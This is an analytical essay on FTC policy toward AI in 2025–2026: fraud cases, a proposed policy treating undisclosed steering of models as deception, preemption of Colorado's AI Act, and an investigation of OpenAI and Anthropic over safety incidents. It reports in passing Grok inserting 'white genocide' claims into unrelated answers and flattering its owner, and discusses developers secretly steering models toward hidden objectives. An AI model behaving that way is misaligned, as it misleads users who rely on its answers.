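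Deleting the January 2025 post did not change the law. The post was never formal guidance, as Mintz's *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* (2025) told clients. In the post, FTC staff wrote that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Ferguson had made a similar point in his Rytr dissent, writing that the law should punish people who use AI to lie and steal just as if they had used "quill and parchment".

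Companies did lose some practical advice. In the post, FTC staff had discussed the agency's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color. Staff concluded that companies should test such systems before and after they start using them. The FTC can still bring a similar case, but a small company without specialist lawyers is now less likely to anticipate one.

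### The cases that continued

Rytr was one of five cases in Operation AI Comply, a group of enforcement actions Khan's FTC announced in September 2024. Three of the others involved deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith. The remaining case was against DoNotPay, which had promised to replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. The FTC (2024) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers. Ferguson supported that case on the same day he dissented in Rytr. DoNotPay had made the misleading claims itself, so the FTC did not have to prove anything about what the company's customers did.

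Ferguson's FTC has kept bringing cases of this kind. It alleged that Workado exaggerated how accurately its detector spotted AI-written text. It also alleged that Workado advertised the tool as developed on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the model was trained to work effectively only on academic writing. The agency accused Air AI of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The proposed order in that case includes an $18 million judgment and would bar the company from selling business opportunities.

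Another case concerned "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations picked up by their smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and instead resold data brokers' email lists at a large markup. A media conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller companies agreed to pay $25,000 each.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI itself and continued enforcement against false claims about it. This description is fair, but the enforcement against false claims mostly continues earlier policy, since Ferguson had already voted for nearly all of the Khan-era consumer cases on AI. Many of these cases involve ordinary fraud with AI in the sales pitch. They reveal little about what a large developer owes to people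 harmed by its model if it advertised the model truthfully.

Setting aside the Rytr order was the FTC's first action to carry out the Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy, and DiResta's August 2026 survey mentions no other AI order that the agency has set aside. The FTC may have decided that the other orders were sound, or it may not have finished reviewing them. Dropped investigations are harder to count because the FTC can close one without announcing it. The nearest public example is the Snap complaint, which the Commission has not acted on since the Justice Department returned it, but Ferguson had opposed that case six months before the White House asked for a review.

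## New federal claims over AI: model accuracy, state laws and the OpenAI and Anthropic investigation

The Rytr decision narrowed what the FTC could demand of AI companies, but two actions the agency took in 2026 would expand it. In July the Commission proposed treating some undisclosed design choices in AI models as deception, and using that reasoning against state AI laws. It also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers after a series of safety incidents.

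### The president's instruction

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to replace differing state laws with a single national AI policy. The order directed the FTC to issue a statement explaining when the federal ban on deception preempts, or displaces, "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) objected that the order left the agency no discretion by saying the statement "must" explain this. The White House had therefore assumed that some state laws were preempted before the FTC examined the question.

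The FTC (2026) released its proposed accuracy statement on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until July 31. Ferguson said the final policy would advance "President Donald Trump's goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". That is an odd purpose for a policy on deception, since the legal test is only whether customers are likely to be misled.

The Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated July 7, lists it as a proposal. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, although some websites describe one from March 2026.

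### From slogans to a legal promise

The FTC's argument starts with how AI companies advertise their products. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency quotes Anthropic calling Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI calling Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", and similar language from OpenAI. The FTC infers from these statements that the whole industry has promised to aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It adds that people rely on this promise, citing a *Forbes* column in which over 90% of users did not fact-check AI answers.

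Under this theory, a company breaks the promise if it deliberately steers a model toward an objective that users would not expect and does not tell them. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The company's motive does not matter, so steering a model to obey a state law can be as deceptive as steering it for political reasons. The policy generally does not cover hallucinations (false answers caused by a model's technical limits), refusals to produce legally unprotected content, or limits imposed for cybersecurity.

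A company can still pursue any objective if it clearly discloses that objective to users. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

This goes well beyond the cases against DoNotPay and Workado, in which the FTC compared a specific claim with what the product could do. Here it first has to decide what a slogan promises. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) supports the disclosure standard and the exception for hallucinations, but argues that lines such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, the kind of boast that customers do not take literally. He writes that if the FTC believes people hear a promise about how a model was trained, its own 1983 test calls for evidence such as surveys. The fact-checking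 figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think the developer was aiming for.

The FTC also concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this, but it offers no clear way to tell an expected objective from an unexpected one. Sayyed suggests collecting evidence first, through 6(b) orders or a rulemaking. Ferguson had already said his chatbot study would help show what consumers expect from chatbots, so it is strange that the FTC proposed a policy about those expectations before finishing the study.

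### A hiring model in Colorado

The FTC's main example of a troublesome state law is Colorado's AI Act. xAI sued to block the original version in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. On April 27, a federal court stopped Colorado from enforcing it. Legislators then replaced it with a law that was enacted on May 14 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

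The new version covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, explain that developers must supply documentation and that businesses using the systems must notify the people affected. In discrimination cases under existing state law, the new law divides fault between developers and their customers, and developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says the result "poses many of the same concerns".

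Suppose a developer sells employers a model that scores job applicants, and advertises that the model correctly predicts good performance 80% of the time. The developer finds that the model scores women lower than men. It adjusts the model without telling anyone because it is worried about liability in Colorado.

The deception test starts with whether the developer has said or left out something misleading, which depends on what the adjustment did. The ACLU (2026) cites a LinkedIn algorithm that favored men because they hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. If the developer removed a signal like that, the model might still be right at least 80% of the time, and the advertisement would remain true. If accuracy fell to 74% and the developer still advertised 80%, the claim would be false. The FTC could bring such a case today without any new policy, as it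 did against Workado.

The accuracy statement would matter most if the developer had made no measurable promise and had advertised only that its model finds "the best candidates". The FTC would then have to show how a reasonable customer, in this case an employer, understood those words. The ACLU argues that people may reasonably expect an AI tool to comply with the law. Employers seem especially likely to expect this, because they must obey discrimination law themselves and could be sued over the tool's results. The last step, materiality, would probably be easy to prove, because employers care how a model ranks applicants.

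The developer could comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5 by telling employers that it adjusts scores to reduce differences between groups and explaining how this affects accuracy.

### Free speech

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no neutral model for the FTC to protect. After its initial training on text, a model is of little use for many tasks. Developers make it useful through further training, in which they choose how it should behave and people rate which answers are better. The groups say these choices are editorial, like a newspaper's, and protected by the First Amendment. They ask readers to imagine the FTC telling newspapers that promise the truth to change their editing or carry a prominent warning about their ideology.

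Fentonmiller, in Techdirt, gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview and advertises that it "tells you the truth". He argues that it might face charges under the proposal for giving religious answers, because customers could struggle to reconcile its disclaimer with its slogan. The FTC has already tried a similar theory on news. In February 2026 it warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users, according to the Cato Institute.

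The best reply is that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. A company that advertises a politically neutral chatbot and secretly instructs it to favor one party has lied about its product. The three digital rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to do something other than what the company claims. The Supreme Court has also not decided whether training a model counts as protected editing. Sayyed proposes limiting the policy to claims that someone can check, such as whether a model used the sources it was supposed to. That would answer much of the objection, because the FTC would not have to decide which opinions are accurate.

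The FTC's examples make the proposal harder to defend. They include "equity", "left-wing ideology" and efforts to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a model away from what the user wanted. The FTC exempts some of these refusals without explaining why users would expect them. In a July 2025 order on "woke AI" in government, Trump wrote that the federal government should be slow to regulate how private companies' models work. The three groups warn that a future Commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

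### Whether removing bias makes a model less accurate

Civil rights groups dispute the FTC's factual claims. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center argues that testing AI systems and removing bias makes them "more accurate, not less". The Lawyers' Committee adds that biased systems have wrongly denied people housing and credit, and that the FTC has not documented any customer being deceived because a company obeyed a state AI law.

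They are right that bias can be a kind of error. A model trained on a company's past promotions may predict well whom that company would have promoted but badly who would do the job best. But Williamson's claim is too general. If a model's predictions are already sound and a developer forces it to select equal shares of every group, it will usually lose some accuracy. The FTC is right that buyers may want to know about such a trade-off, but it has less reason to assume that every attempt to reduce bias involves one.

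The ACLU accepts that a chatbot's answers can be protected speech, but it argues separately that discrimination in hiring is conduct, which states have long been free to regulate. On this view, a law against discriminatory hiring tools does not suppress truthful speech. The Justice Department replied in the xAI case that Colorado's original law itself forced companies to treat people differently by group. If so, the law may be unconstitutional, but that would not mean that a developer obeying it had deceived its customers.

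### Can a policy statement override a state law?

Federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The FTC writes that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That is true, but the FTC has not identified a law that requires deception. Colorado's law does not forbid the developer in the hiring example from disclosing what it did, and the FTC says that good disclosure prevents deception. The FTC's own reasoning therefore implies that there is no conflict, as Sayyed argues.

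The document is also weak because courts give little weight to an agency's views on preemption announced in a policy statement. The only case the FTC cites on the point concerned natural gas pipelines, over which Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control. Congress has given the FTC no such control over AI. The three digital rights groups note that the Federal Communications Commission tried in 2008 to enforce an internet policy statement against Comcast, and an appeals court threw out the order. Executive Order 14365 also calls for legislation to preempt state AI laws, which would be largely unnecessary if the FTC could preempt them on its own.

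The FTC's best reply is that the statement does not need legal force of its own because Section 5 is binding, and a court might find that Section 5 conflicts with a particular state requirement. Even Sayyed agrees that obeying a state law is no defense for a company that makes deceptive claims. But this claim is much narrower than the one the White House asked the FTC to make.

The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) shows that even critics of state regulation dislike the proposal. The free-market think tank counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states. It worries that the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone, because companies cannot build fifty versions of a chatbot. It still objects to "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC and wants Congress to set a national framework. The accuracy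 statement would do little about R Street's main worry, because many state laws require testing, audits or notices, which add to costs without changing a model's output.

The proposal may influence companies even if no court accepts it. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* already advises them to consider whether complying with state laws could affect what users expect from a model. The Lawyers' Committee fears some companies will respond by doing less to prevent discrimination. A cautious company would do better to disclose more, since this protects it under both state and federal law.

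### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. A spokesperson told CBS News that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that the agency was expected to demand information within weeks. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models and does not sell a chatbot.

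On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) broke the story for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Most of what outsiders know about the demands' contents comes from her unnamed source, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The source said each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC would send demands to outside AI organizations later and would compel top executives to testify. Demands for testimony reportedly followed on October 26.

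If the source is right, the FTC may be preparing an ordinary deception case. It could compare what the companies told customers about safety with their own records. METR's evaluations would help because they come from outside the companies. An unfairness case would be harder if an incident happened during testing and no customer was hurt, since the FTC would have to show a significant risk of concrete harm.

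Ferguson wanted to study the market for companion chatbots before suing anyone, but the FTC began investigating possible violations by OpenAI and Anthropic without first doing a study. He still believes the law should punish false claims, but he is now willing to look for them at the largest AI developers.

### Consumer protection or uneven pressure

The simplest explanation is that the FTC is doing its job. Companies that sell AI to the public had safety incidents, and the agency wants to know whether they misled their customers or left them exposed to harm. It is investigating competitors together, and a request for marketing materials is to be expected in a consumer protection case.

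Others suspect political pressure. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned of uneven treatment by the government. Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in February 2026 and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. In their July comment on the accuracy statement, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF contrasted this with the treatment of xAI. They said the FTC had never investigated xAI over episodes such as Grok bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions and praising Elon Musk, xAI's owner, unrealistically.

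Grok would be a natural test of the FTC's accuracy theory, because xAI advertised it as "truth-seeking". But the FTC relied mainly on a Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks to support its claim that companies distort facts on purpose. This is fairly good evidence that the accuracy statement has a political slant.

It is weaker evidence about the investigation, because OpenAI is also a target and the "other AI companies" the FTC mentioned could include xAI, one of the seven companies in the chatbot study. A better test will be whether the FTC asks xAI, Google and Meta the same questions about similar incidents, and whether any complaint identifies specific false claims or injuries. The president can now fire commissioners at will, so they have less protection if he wants one company treated more harshly than another.

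The investigation is also in some tension with the White House's approach to AI. On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed the investigation, AI companies signed a White House accord on self-regulation. Voluntary rules do not prevent the FTC from enforcing Section 5, and they may even help it. If a company tells customers that it follows the accord and then breaks its commitments, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception.
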